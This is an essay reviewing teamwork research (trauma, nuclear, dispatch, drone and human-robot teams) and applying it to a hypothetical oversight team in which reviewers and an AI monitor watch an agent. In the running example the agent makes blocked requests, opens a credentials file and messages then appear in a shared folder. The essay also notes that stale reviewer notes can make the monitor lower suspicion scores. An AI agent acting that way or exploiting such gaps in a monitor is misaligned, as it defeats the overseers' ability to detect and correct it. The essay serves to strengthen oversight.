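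In half of the groups, at least one physician also wrongly reported that the lungs sounded different or that one side was silent. This happened significantly more often in groups that missed the diagnosis, and the researchers interpret it as confirmation bias, the tendency to perceive what one already believes. No colleague corrected any of these reports, even when several physicians had listened to the same chest.

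Fourteen of the 20 groups failed to find the cause unaided, even though all three members of each group were physicians who could do what the others were doing. They had about as much overlapping knowledge as cross-training could give a team, so this result casts some doubt on the idea that people need to understand each other's jobs.

### Silence mistaken for an all-clear

Tschan and colleagues noticed another way for groups to lose information. A physician would read the patient's chart, find something pivotal, and not mention it. The others knew that someone had read the chart, so they took the silence as a sign that it contained nothing critical. Tschan and colleagues call this illusory transactive memory, because members wrongly assume that a colleague has checked something and would have told them if it mattered.

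This is worse than having nobody read the chart, because someone might notice an unread chart and pick it up. Knowing who is responsible for what can also make a team overlook things, because physicians who were more confident that reading the chart was a colleague's job had less reason to read it themselves.

A simple remedy is for whoever reads the chart to report what is in it, even if only to say that nothing seems relevant. In the 2 a.m. alert, the specialist who finds the credentials file should tell the reviewer about it, even if he thinks it is normal. The system should likewise record which logs the automated monitor processes. Otherwise, when the monitor raises no alert, people can't tell whether it scored the relevant log as harmless or never received it.

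Spoken reports can be wrong. Hunziker and colleagues examined 201 pieces of information that 20 teams gave to people who joined a simulated cardiac arrest late, and found that 18 per cent were inaccurate. Quantities that changed over time, such as the number of shocks or the dose of a drug, were especially likely to be wrong. People made significantly fewer errors when someone had already stated the fact in the form the team would need later, such as "this is the third defibrillation at 300 joules".

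### When nuclear crews build a common picture

Some earlier research had suggested that good crews stand out by adapting in a crisis, and some that they use quiet periods to prepare. In *Effects of Adaptive Behaviors and Shared Mental Models on Control Crew Performance*, Waller, Gupta and Giambatista (2004) studied 14 nuclear control room crews during monitoring, routine work and non-routine situations to examine whether good crews develop a shared mental model before an emergency or during it.

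Waller and colleagues found few differences in adaptive behaviour between better and worse crews during monitoring or routine work. Once a non-routine situation began, the two groups differed significantly in how they collected information, how they developed a shared mental model, and how members interacted while developing it.

Cross-training, by contrast, happens before the emergency, so it can teach a reviewer what the specialist does with an alert but not why this particular agent made forty blocked requests tonight. She and the specialist have to build that part of their shared mental model during the incident, and their earlier training is useful only if it helps them do so.

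Waller and colleagues also warned that crews might collect information and divide up tasks because they have been trained to, yet still fail because they lack an overall grasp of the plant's condition, the problem and the plan. In *Adaptive Team Behaviors for Coping with Unexpected and Unknown Situations*, Kleindienst, Brüngger and colleagues tested this idea at a Swiss nuclear plant, using 16 simulations of problems that no standard procedure would solve. They adapted Waller's method of coding behaviour and treated group discussion about the cause and the decision as the time when a crew built its shared model. Instructors rated the technical quality of each solution.

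They found no significant relationship between discussion and performance. The instructors rated nearly all the crews highly, which left little difference in performance to explain, and 16 simulations is a small sample. But the result shows that Waller's finding isn't easy to reproduce. The better crews tended to start their first discussion later, perhaps because they gathered more facts first, but this correlation (0.32) was also not significant.

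A further study of nuclear crews seems to favour less talk. Psych Safety's *The Benefits of Flexible Team Interaction During Crises* summarises work from 2009 by Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller, who recorded 14 crews during the first 15 minutes of a simulated crisis and searched for recurring patterns of interaction. The better crews had fewer patterns, and theirs were shorter and involved fewer people and less back-and-forth. (Waller co-wrote both this study and the one from 2004, and both had 14 crews, so they may not be independent.)

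This doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefit of talking to the room, because a remark that everyone hears and nobody has to answer is about as short as an interaction can be. A crew could say everything important in a few such remarks, while another crew kept repeating itself. Counting patterns doesn't show whether anyone mentioned the decisive fact.

### Offering information before anyone asks

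In *Teamwork skills, shared mental models, and performance in simulated trauma teams*, Westli, Johnsen and colleagues (2010) studied video recordings of 27 Norwegian hospital teams treating a simulated patient with serious injuries. Each team had five or six members, including a surgeon, an anaesthesiologist and a radiographer. Psychologists counted behaviours they took as signs of a shared mental model, such as giving a colleague information before being asked. Clinicians separately rated the medical care.

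Teams that volunteered more information received better ratings for overall medical management (correlation 0.51). The amount of information volunteered predicted these ratings better than general teamwork skills did. The finding supports volunteering information, but it is weaker evidence about mental models, because the researchers inferred the models from the behaviour. A nurse may announce a falling blood pressure because she knows what the surgeon is about to do, or because she was trained to announce every change.

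The numbers also have an odd feature. The clinicians scored each team in a second way, by adding up ratings for five parts of the procedure, such as airway and breathing. This total correlated 0.90 with the overall rating, so the two measures were nearly interchangeable. Yet volunteering information correlated only 0.09 with the total. If two measures correlate at $a$, and something else correlates with one of them at $b$, its correlation with the other can be no lower than

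$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.51$, the minimum is about 0.08, so the reported figure is barely possible, which suggests an error. Westli and colleagues' description of their regression adds to the doubt, because it links the benefit of volunteering information to the total, while their correlations link it to the overall rating.

In another result that runs against the theory, teams whose members gave each other more support had lower total scores. In Sabella's helicopter simulator, more backup had gone with better performance. Perhaps members of the struggling trauma teams needed more help. In any case, counting helpful acts is a poor way to tell whether a team is doing well.

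Members of a trauma team can see each other, but members of an oversight team often communicate only through messages and forms. Johnsen, Espevik and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinating Mechanisms Are More Important Than Team Processes*, studied a more comparable arrangement in 80 teams on real missions in Bergen, Norway. Each team had two ambulance workers and a dispatcher who spoke to them from elsewhere. After each mission, the dispatcher rated how well the team had developed a shared understanding, and the researchers counted types of communication in the recordings.

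Dispatchers who reported more shared understanding were also more satisfied with the team's performance (a correlation of 0.60) and thought the team had a better overview of the situation (0.56). But each dispatcher gave all these ratings on one sheet of paper, so one who felt good about a mission could easily have marked everything high. The ratings of shared understanding were almost uncorrelated with how often people confirmed messages (−0.06) and with the number of teamwork behaviours in the recordings (0.04). The study's full model also fitted the data poorly, with a fit index of 0.57, where a value near 0.95 is good.

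Dispatchers reported less shared understanding on missions they found complex, so it may be easier to achieve on simpler missions, where teams need it less. Since nobody checked the ratings against the patient's actual condition, a team that confidently agreed on the wrong cause could have scored highly.

*The effect of social interaction on decision making in emergency ambulance teams* measured a more useful outcome, whether the team chose the correct intervention. Teams with high scores had talked more. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that what ambulance workers say to each other affects the treatment as well as their opinion of the teamwork.

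### Whether scattered clues require shared expertise

The case for teaching everyone about everyone else's work often rests on an argument like this:

1. The clues to the cause are spread across people with different roles.
2. A clue is useful only to someone who sees its significance.
3. Therefore each member must understand the others' tasks.

Clues are usually spread across the team. Kleindienst and colleagues say that nobody in a nuclear control room ever has complete information about the situation. This is also why a team can do better than its best member. *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge (2007)* proposes that groups can outperform individuals when information is unevenly distributed, as long as there are no imbalances of certain kinds in how they process it.

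Somebody also has to see what a clue means, but it needn't be the person who found it. A laboratory technician can read out a dangerously high potassium level without knowing what potassium does to the heart, as long as a doctor hears the number. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, because people sometimes pass on facts they don't fully understand.

One reply to the argument is that members need only know which observations matter to whom, and say them aloud. The results from the trauma teams and the penicillin case fit this reply fairly well. *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models* supports it in another way, with data from 306 air traffic controllers and the safety and efficiency records of 47 airports. The researchers measured how far controllers agreed about how positions depend on one another and about which cues call for which strategy. Neither kind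 of agreement had a significant straightforward relationship with safety or efficiency, but the two interacted to predict both. Knowing that a colleague depends on you may be of little use if you can't tell which cue should prompt you to act.

The argument that this reply opposes is still partly right, because anyone who knows that an observation matters to a colleague already knows something about that colleague's work. People can quickly learn a list of such observations, but the list can only include the ones they have thought of, and an unfamiliar failure may produce clues that aren't on it. Telling members to report anything abnormal doesn't solve this, because a decisive fact can be normal by the standards of the person who holds it. Telling them to report everything would overwhelm the reviewer, who already has thirty alerts waiting.

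Colleagues also have to take in what they hear. *Team talk and team activity in simulated medical emergencies* includes a transcript in which a physician asks whether the patient could have a central nervous system problem, just as another physician is ordering blood samples. The second physician asks "What?", and the first has to repeat the question. If the first had not repeated it, the team would have missed a possible diagnosis that someone had already said aloud.

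According to Psych Safety's *Crisis-Ready Teams*, a summary of a book by Waller and Kaplan, people from different professions can draw different conclusions from the same information, so they have to say what they think it means. Good teams that mix professions spend longer sharing information before they decide.

### One patient, three records

Gross, Rusin and colleagues (2019), in *Microlearning for patient safety*, ran a simulation in which teams of three medical students treated a patient who had fainted for no clear reason. Each student had different clues, one from the ambulance record, another from surgical department records, and the third from internal medicine records. Before the simulation, the students watched a five-minute video about a team briefing. In one version, actors demonstrated a routine called Team Check, in which the team states the problem, plans the next steps and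 assigns tasks, and the speaker asks the others to confirm each part. Students who watched this version spent more time coordinating than those who watched a lecture version, but carried out just as many medical measures.

Gross and colleagues did not test whether pooling the records led to the right diagnosis. A made-up case with the same three roles shows what that would require. A 72-year-old woman has fainted at home. She is pale, with low blood pressure and a normal pulse of 72 beats per minute. The cause is bleeding from a stomach ulcer, and each team member holds one of the facts below.

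| Member | Clue | Why it seems unimportant | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance worker | Her blood pressure kept falling while she lay down | Low pressure is common after fainting | A simple faint should improve when the patient lies down |
| Internal medicine doctor | She started taking a beta-blocker last month | It is a common heart drug | It slows the heart, so a normal pulse doesn't rule out bleeding |
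| Surgeon | She has taken anti-inflammatory painkillers since a knee operation | They are routine after surgery | They can make the stomach bleed |

If the ambulance worker says nothing, the team will probably think she simply fainted. If the team doesn't know about the beta-blocker, her normal pulse will seem to rule out serious bleeding, because blood loss usually makes the heart beat faster. If they don't know about the painkillers, they may blame the beta-blocker, since it also lowers blood pressure. Together, the three facts give the team good reason to check for bleeding, though they don't prove it.

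Full cross-training would require each of the three to learn the other two jobs. One arrangement that takes less training relies on the internal medicine doctor, who knows what all three facts mean. The other two don't need to know anything about beta-blockers. The ambulance worker only has to realise that the hospital's monitor shows the current pressure and not the earlier readings. The surgeon only has to realise that his colleague hasn't seen his department's prescriptions and that drugs can cause fainting.

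The team can succeed even if nobody understands all three facts. Suppose the surgeon asks whether the painkillers have caused bleeding. The ambulance worker disagrees because the patient's pulse would be faster. The internal medicine doctor hadn't thought of bleeding, but she knows that beta-blockers slow the pulse, so she points out that a normal pulse doesn't rule out bleeding in this patient. The ambulance worker then remembers that the patient's blood pressure kept falling, which fits the surgeon's idea.

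This works because the ambulance worker gave a reason. If he had only said it was a simple faint, the internal medicine doctor wouldn't have known that his opinion depended on the pulse, and she would have had nothing to correct. That may be why explicit reasoning was associated with success among the physicians in the penicillin case. When people state their reasons, colleagues can spot false assumptions within their own field without having learned the speaker's job.

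At a minimum, each member of this team must know what their own clue can imply, know that the others can't see it, and notice when a colleague's reasoning conflicts with it. That is much less demanding than being able to do the others' jobs. Half an hour of positional clarification, in which members explain what they can and can't see, would cover a good part of it. Members would still need practice in giving reasons, which a job swap may not provide.

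A deeper understanding of a colleague's work is more useful when the colleague's clue may be wrong. The ambulance worker's clue is a quantity that changes over time, which is what people tended to misreport in the resuscitation study. A doctor who has ridden in an ambulance might ask whether the cuff had slipped or whether someone had used a different machine. But the physicians who listened to the mannequin's chest knew enough to correct each other, and none of them did. Understanding a colleague's task makes it possible to check their observation, but someone still has to decide to do so. Hunziker and colleagues found that senior physicians who joined a resuscitation last helped most by asking good questions that drew attention to possible problems, rather than by taking over.

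The example also depends on established medical knowledge. Between them, the people in the room know that painkillers can cause bleeding and that beta-blockers slow the pulse. An oversight team may face a failure that no existing knowledge explains. The reviewer, the specialist and the incident lead could then share all their facts and reasons and still not know the cause. The lead would have to decide without a diagnosis whether to pause the agent.

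## Drone and emergency-dispatch teams with an AI member

The crews described so far consisted entirely of people, who can mention a fact before anyone asks for it. A machine can do this only to the extent that its designers have equipped it to, and its human teammates may also change what they say and when. Nancy Cooke's laboratory in Arizona, which developed perturbation training, studied these changes by having a computer program act as the pilot of a simulated drone.

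### A synthetic pilot with two human teammates

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a task in which three teammates photograph targets from a drone and communicate only by text chat. The navigator tells the pilot about the next waypoint, including any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot then agrees on a speed and altitude with the photographer, who takes the picture and tells the other two whether it is good enough to move on. Each member needs something from the others at every target, and a late message delays the team.

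The synthetic pilot came from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and ran on ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. It had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

In the main experiment, 70 people took part in 30 teams. Ten teams had the synthetic pilot, and ten had a human novice as pilot. In the other ten, a trained researcher flew the drone and asked teammates for information at scripted moments. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

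| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (from 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (from 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

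The difference in team score between the synthetic and novice groups could easily be chance, so a team with this program did about as well as a team of three novices. But it was less efficient at each target, where the members depend on each other most.

The program could fly well enough to average 889 in 120 test runs with simple software in the other two seats, better than the human novices. With people in those seats, it averaged 608. Some of that drop may reflect malfunctions rather than poor teamwork, because in four missions the program stopped responding to teammates who were writing to it clearly and on time. Its scores also varied three times as much as the novices' did. Still, anyone who had tested it only with other software would have badly overestimated how well it would do in a real team.

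Researchers call volunteering information "pushing" and asking for it "pulling." Members of the all-human teams asked fewer questions by the last mission, presumably because they had learned what the others needed and sent it unasked. In the teams with the synthetic pilot, the number of questions stayed flat and members repeated their requests more often.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the synthetic pilot's teams asked for information ("pulled") more than they volunteered it ("pushed"). The counts don't quite support that, since these teams asked fewer questions than either kind of human team, even at the end. The counts do suggest that members didn't learn to anticipate one another. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) also compared three kinds of team. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, adds that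 synthetic teammates were slower to respond to changes.

The pilot's behaviour also affected the other two members. Navigators and photographers were ordinary participants in every group, yet only the teams with the expert pilot improved significantly over the missions. Their odds of dealing with an unexpected obstacle, such as a new target, were about four times those of the novice teams. The expert also flew better, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of well-timed questions. When the researchers later analysed the timing of messages, they found the most rigid patterns in teams with the synthetic pilot and the least stable ones in novice teams, with the expert's teams in between.

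People had to adapt their writing to the program, too. The researchers told navigators to put everything about a waypoint into one message. If a navigator used several, the photographer might ask for more altitude at the current target between them, and the program might apply the request to the wrong waypoint. A human pilot could make the same mistake, but would be more likely to ask which waypoint the photographer meant.

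Some changes came from people's expectations of a machine alone. In an earlier experiment, every team had a human pilot, but the researchers told half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. Navigators and photographers in those teams gave the pilot more suggestions, reported less workload in later missions, and liked the pilot more. Cooke and colleagues suspect that people feel a greater need to control a machine. If so, whether a monitor is called a teammate or a tool might change what reviewers tell it, even if the software is the same.

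### When the display fails and when the pilot fails

In a later experiment by the same group, a researcher in another room played the synthetic pilot and copied its limited way of communicating. The teams flew ten missions, during which the researchers introduced faults. Sometimes a display showed incorrect data, such as the wrong distance to a target, and sometimes the synthetic pilot malfunctioned. In the last mission, the teams also faced a simulated cyber-attack.

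With practice, teams overcame more of the display faults but fewer of the pilot's faults, and they handled the attack poorly. One possible reason is that a member who sees an odd number on a display can check it with a colleague, but when the pilot malfunctions, the others can no longer rely on the member who normally tells them what the drone is doing. In one team that overcame only the display fault, the navigator took no part in the conversation while the pilot was malfunctioning.

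Bhatti, Demir and colleagues found a similar withdrawal in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*. Under degraded conditions, people trusted each other more and volunteered more information to each other, but they trusted the AI teammate less and volunteered less to it. Although it is sensible to trust a faulty machine less, giving it less information may not be, because a machine working from wrong information may especially need correction.

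*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of training on 30 teams of three, with a researcher playing the agent. In one, people practised with an agent that exchanged information at the right times, in the hope that they would pick up its habits. These teams communicated better and performed better under degraded conditions. The other training emphasised the agent's shortcomings. It seemed to give people realistic expectations and keep their trust steady, but these teams did not outperform the control group.

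An earlier report, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human Autonomy Teaming*, also found that teams with coordination training were more likely to overcome failures in the agent's reasoning. This suggests that reviewers on an oversight team should practise exchanging information with the AI monitor, as well as being told about its weaknesses. But a human played the agent in these experiments, and a real AI monitor has to be capable of the coordination habits that the training is meant to spread.

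### Emergency dispatch with one or two AI teammates

*Let's Think Together!*, by Schelble and colleagues, compared three-member teams that included one or two AI teammates with a control group of all-human teams. The teams worked in NeoCITIES, a simulation of emergency response in which members share out scarce resources before time runs out. The researchers compared the teams' performance, the similarity of their mental models and people's trust in their teammates, and combined these measures with qualitative evidence.

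Shared understanding developed in much the same way in teams with and without AI members. It built up over repeated rounds, and communication sped it up. But teams with AI members benefited in particular from explicit goals and from messages about what a member was doing or about to do.

Suppose a human dispatcher keeps the last fire engine at the station. Her colleague can guess that she expects a second fire, because he would do the same. If a program keeps the engine back, he can't tell whether it is reserving the engine for another fire or has failed to assign it. A short message stating the action and its purpose would let him tell which.

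People trusted the AI teammates less than human ones and felt that their teams had less shared understanding. Measures of how similar the teammates' mental models were gave inconsistent results. These results are hard to interpret, partly because a team with two AI members has only one human. Comparing that person's mental model with a program's requires deciding what counts as the program's model, and a different decision might change the result.

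Like the Bergen dispatchers' ratings, a weak feeling of shared understanding doesn't prove that a team is coordinating badly. People may also be right to trust a particular program less than a person.

### Language models as partners

The machine partners in these experiments were much less fluent than today's. The synthetic pilot probably would not have recognised "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area", but a current language model easily would, so much of the advice to the navigators is obsolete. Fluent partners may be no better at noticing what their teammates don't know, and their fluency could make that weakness harder to spot.

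Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested real people working with a language model. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that participants in a conversation share and know they share. People build it by checking their understanding as they talk. In classic experiments, one person described an unfamiliar shape to another over the telephone, at first in long phrases and eventually by a short name that both understood.

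Language models can settle on shared names too, but repeating a partner's words doesn't prove that either party can act on them. Poelitz and colleagues therefore built their benchmark around a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together, and varied how much of the situation the partners could see. Misunderstandings then show up in the partners' moves as well as in their conversation.

In an online study with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, the benchmark reproduced established findings about human pairs and showed clear differences when one partner was an AI. It can detect problems such as long replies, single answers where a dialogue is needed, and a tendency to leave the person to repair most misunderstandings.

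People also contribute to the problem. Poelitz and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. Similarly, a reviewer who gets an odd explanation from the monitor might close the alert without correcting it, so the monitor would rely on the same false assumption next time.

To improve on this, a machine would need some idea of what its partner is thinking. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, collected data that could help. They studied 25 pairs of people working without AI. One person in each pair used text chat to describe a route marked on their map, and the other drew it on a map without the route. Participants then labelled each of 2,987 actions with the team's goal at that moment, what they thought their partner intended, and their own reasoning.

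In about half of the pairs, the person giving directions could watch the drawing as it developed. Participants in these pairs judged that their partner had understood them and was aligned in about 67 per cent of actions, compared with 52 per cent in the other pairs (figures calculated by combining the published averages). With so few pairs, this difference could be chance, and the ratings measure only whether participants felt understood. Still, seeing a partner's work plausibly reduces the need to ask about it.

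Chen and colleagues also asked six language models to predict what people would do next and how they had labelled their actions. Information about people's mental models helped predict their behaviour, but the language models were still limited in their ability to infer people's reasoning. If monitors have the same limitation, a reviewer can't expect a monitor to work out from her clicks why she closed an alert.

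In the third project, *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which one language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played every team member, including those meant to be human. The teams analysed archaeological data and submitted a conclusion, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1.

A single agent scored 0.71. Adding one simulated colleague lowered the score to 0.68 or 0.69, depending on the colleague's role, and adding two lowered it to 0.63, even though the larger teams exchanged more messages. In one session, a colleague suggested a criterion for the analysis, the agent misapplied it, and nobody checked the result before it went into the conclusion.

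Kotalwar and colleagues then had the teams, before they began, write a shared memory based on Wegner's idea of transactive memory. It listed who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the conclusion would need. The teams also chose approval points, which are actions that a particular member has to approve before they take effect. The shared memory and approval points together raised the average for three-member teams by 0.13, to about 0.76.

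This improvement mostly made up for the harm of adding colleagues. The final score was 0.05 above the single agent's, a difference of about one standard error of either average. Since every member was the same model with different instructions, extra colleagues may have brought little new knowledge. Human specialists would bring more, but they get tired and may approve things without reading them. The experiment is a good reason to test approval points with people, though it is weak evidence about how well those points would work.

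### Why the same records are not enough

Lindley and colleagues argue that giving the monitor and the reviewers access to all the same records would not give them a shared basis for action, because a record can stay the same while its significance changes. They use the term "coordination continuity" for how well collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work proceeds.

The argument draws on three cases involving real people. In a small scientific team, an AI agent asked structured questions before starting an analysis, and three members gave three different answers to one of them. The members discussed it and agreed, but such discussions were often missing from the records the agent used. Someone who took over the work later could see what the team had decided but not always why.

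Members of a machine-learning team left meetings believing they had the same objective, then discovered at a later meeting that they had interpreted it differently. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow. The researchers' own team kept its goals in files that its agents consulted first, but these files often stayed the same while the team's thinking developed in meetings. The repository also contained transcripts of 186 meetings, so an agent could have access to the newer reasoning and still work from an old goal.

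Lindley and colleagues explain these problems by distinguishing a record from its current status. A goal may be current or superseded, a plan may be tentative or agreed, and one person may consider evidence verified when another doesn't. This status may not appear in the file. Their three cases illustrate the framework but don't test it, and without comparison groups they can't show how much difference tracking status would make. The argument is still plausible, because someone who has the document can still follow an out-of-date instruction.

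It also shows a limit of the shared memory in the simulated teams, which members could consult but not update once the task began. That may be fine for a short analysis, but during an overnight shift, a list of who is responsible for what becomes misleading as soon as someone leaves.

Suppose the reviewer in the 2 a.m. example closed an alert about blocked requests at 12:30 a.m. with the note "harmless, software update". That was reasonable at the time, but at 1 a.m. the agent opened the credentials file, and messages then appeared in the shared folder. Everyone can still read her note, but it is no longer a good reason to ignore the next forty blocked requests. If the monitor treats the note as a standing instruction, it may lower the suspicion score of the most important alert.

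### What the monitor and the reviewers must tell each other

None of these studies involved a monitor watching another AI, so applying them to an oversight team takes some guesswork. They suggest, however, that the monitor should report changes without being asked, as well as raise alarms. When the agent opens the credentials file, for example, the monitor should tell the reviewer that an alert she closed half an hour earlier now looks different, because she would otherwise have no reason to reopen it.

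The monitor should also report its own actions and the assumptions behind them. It might report that it gave the blocked requests a low score because of her note, so that she could correct the assumption. The National Academies committee similarly suggests that an AI system may need a model of its own performance and limits so that it can alert people when they need to step in.

The monitor has to choose what to tell each person so that it doesn't flood people with messages. It can base that choice on the definition of team situation awareness that the committee uses, in which each member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. The specialist needs to know about the credentials file and the messages. The incident lead needs to know that the explanation for the earlier alert is in doubt, and what the consequences of waiting would be.

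People also have to tell the monitor what it can't see, which in this case includes the maintenance calendar, what other agents are running, and any change in what the agent is allowed to do. They should state the purpose of the agent's work, since an action can be normal for one job and suspicious for another. When they close an alert, they should record the reason and what would make it stop applying.

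Giving the monitor facts is safer than giving it conclusions. If the reviewers write "The update runs from midnight to three and affects these two servers," the monitor can still flag a blocked request to a third server, which it couldn't do if they wrote "Ignore network alerts tonight." Even accurate facts can bias the monitor toward the reviewers' explanation. As a safeguard, the monitor could score the log once without the reviewers' notes and once with them, and report both scores. If the alert looks harmless only with the notes, someone should check whether the notes are still true.

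## People and robots learning a task by swapping roles

The synthetic pilot's teammates could send it facts, but they never swapped roles with it. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) designed a way for a person and a robot to swap roles. They copied positional rotation, the deepest form of cross-training, and expected it to bring the person's and the robot's mental models closer together, as it had in human teams.

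A person placed screws in three positions on a workbench, and an industrial robot called Abbie drilled each one. Even in this simple job, people differed in how they liked to work. Some wanted to place all the screws from right to left before Abbie drilled any, while others wanted Abbie to drill each screw before they placed the next. A robot tuned to one worker's habits will get in another's way, so it has to learn what its current partner wants.

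### How the robot represents the job

The robot's mental model is a Markov decision process, a standard four-part mathematical description of a task in which someone repeatedly chooses an action and the situation then changes, partly by chance.

| Part | Symbol | In the screw task |
|---|---|---|
| States | $S$ | The possible arrangements of the bench, such as "screw A placed, nothing drilled" |
| Actions | $A$ | What the robot can do, such as drill a screw or wait |
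| Transition probabilities | $T(s, a, s')$ | The chance that the bench goes from arrangement $s$ to arrangement $s'$ when the robot does $a$ |
| Rewards | $R(s, a)$ | A score for doing $a$ when the bench is in arrangement $s$ |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who later adapted perturbation training for robots, put the number of states at 27, which is the total if each of three positions can be empty, filled or drilled.

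In this model, only the person's behaviour is uncertain. After the robot chooses an action, the next arrangement of the bench depends on what she does, so the transition probabilities are in effect a forecast of her behaviour.

The robot uses these four parts to calculate a policy, which assigns an action to every state. The best policy collects the most reward over the whole job, with later rewards counting slightly less than immediate ones. Nikolaidis and Shah treat the policy as the robot's knowledge of its own role and the transition probabilities as its knowledge of the person's role. The transition probabilities are a numerical version of interpositional knowledge.

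### What each phase changes

Training took place in a virtual copy of the workbench and went through these steps:

1. The designer fills in starting values for the rewards and transition probabilities, and the robot calculates a policy from them.
2. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills, as they will in the real job. The robot records what she does in each state and updates the transition probabilities.
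3. In the rotation phase, they swap. The person drills, and the robot places screws by drawing at random from its own forecast of what she would do. It records when she drills and which screw, and raises the rewards for those actions.
4. The robot calculates a new policy from both updates, and the cycle starts again.

The two phases give the robot different information. It learns what a person will do by watching her place screws, but it learns what she wants the driller to do only when they swap roles and she drills.

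Suppose the designer guesses that the person will start with position A half the time, B 30 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent. The designer also has to choose how many observations, real or imaginary, the guess counts as. If it counts as ten, and the person then starts with A, the probability of A rises from 5/10 to 6/11, or about 0.55. If it counts as only one, the same observation raises the probability from 0.5/1 to 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the designer gives the starting guess too much weight, the robot will take many rounds to learn what this particular person does.

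The reward update is cruder. The robot adds a fixed amount $r$ to the reward for whatever the person did:

$$R(s, a) \leftarrow R(s, a) + r$$

Suppose that when screw A is in place, the reward is 2 for waiting and 1 for drilling, so the robot waits. The person, now doing the robot's job, drills immediately. If $r$ is 5, the reward for drilling rises to 6, and the robot will drill in that state from then on unless rewards later in the job outweigh the difference. If $r$ is 0.5, the reward for drilling rises only to 1.5, and the robot keeps waiting. Nikolaidis and Shah note that $r$ has to be large enough to change the policy, and they present this rule as one example of several possible rules.

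The person can also learn during the rotation phase, when she does the drilling herself and watches the robot place screws the way it predicts she would.

### Measuring agreement and uncertainty

After the training, each participant marked what they would do and what they wanted the robot to do for each arrangement of the bench. The similarity of the participant's and the robot's models is the share of the robot's drilling actions on which its policy matched the participant's wishes, so a match on two out of three scores 0.67.

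To justify aiming for similarity, Nikolaidis and Shah cited experiments by Marks and colleagues, which they read as showing that teams with similar models outperform teams with more accurate but less similar ones. Sabella's results favoured accuracy. The disagreement hardly matters for drilling screws, because the correct order is whatever the person prefers, so a robot that shares her model also has an accurate one.

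Their other measure is entropy, which expresses how uncertain the robot is about the person's next action. If the possible actions have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For the designer's starting guess of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this gives

$$0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 \approx 1.49$$

which is close to the maximum of 1.58 for three equally likely actions. Suppose that after more training the robot gives A a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. Then the entropy is

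$$0.137 + 0.216 + 0.216 \approx 0.57$$

so the robot is much less uncertain. (A fair coin toss has an entropy of exactly 1 bit.)

A whole job involves many such moments. Nikolaidis and Shah therefore used the entropy rate, which averages the entropy over the states, weighting each by how often it occurs:

$$H(X) = -\sum_{s} \mu(s) \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s') \log T(s, \pi(s), s')$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the robot's action in state $s$ and $\mu(s)$ is the long-run share of time spent in that state. If a job had two equally common states, with entropies of 1.49 and 0.57, the entropy rate would be 1.03.

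Low entropy means the robot is confident in its forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong. If the person starts with B, an action the robot gave a probability of 0.3 before training and only 0.05 after, then training has made the forecast worse, even though it cut the entropy by more than half.

### The experiment with 36 people

Nikolaidis and Shah had already tried the method in a virtual environment in *Human-Robot Interactive Planning using Cross-Training* (2012). The robot's model converged better, and people felt that the robot followed their preferences more closely. In 2013 they added a real robot. They recruited 36 people from MIT, asked each how they preferred to do the task, and gave the robot a starting policy that clearly conflicted with that preference.

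They then randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group cross-trained for three rounds. The other placed screws in every round and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. A standard learning algorithm used these ratings to adjust the robot's behaviour and improve its ratings. Afterwards everyone did the job with the physical robot, in their normal roles.

| Average | Cross-training | Learning from rewards |
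|---|---|---|
| Similarity of models (maximum 1) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Person and robot moving at once (seconds) | 5.44 | 3.18 |
| Person idle (seconds) | 7.19 | 10.17 |
| Robot idle (seconds) | 4.61 | 9.22 |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Abbie followed my preferences in the real task (1 to 5) | 4.74 | 3.12 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Concurrent motion, the time when both partners were moving, was 71 per cent higher after cross-training. Nikolaidis and Shah also report that people spent 41 per cent less time idle, but their averages give a reduction of 29 per cent. The 41 per cent figure is how much longer the rewards group waited than the cross-trained group.

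The robot's entropy rate also fell significantly further with cross-training by the end of the third round. This comparison covers only the 28 participants who kept to one preference. The figures for movement and idle time cover 20 people, the largest set who wanted to do the job the same way, placing the next screw while Abbie drilled the last one. Nikolaidis and Shah sensibly restricted these figures because someone who prefers to wait will be idle however well the robot behaves, but this leaves only about ten people in each group, if the split was even.

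The researchers did not compare how quickly the teams finished, because that depended mostly on the person's chosen strategy. Some of the benefit of cross-training may come from extra practice, because those sessions ran slightly longer, by an amount the researchers couldn't measure reliably.

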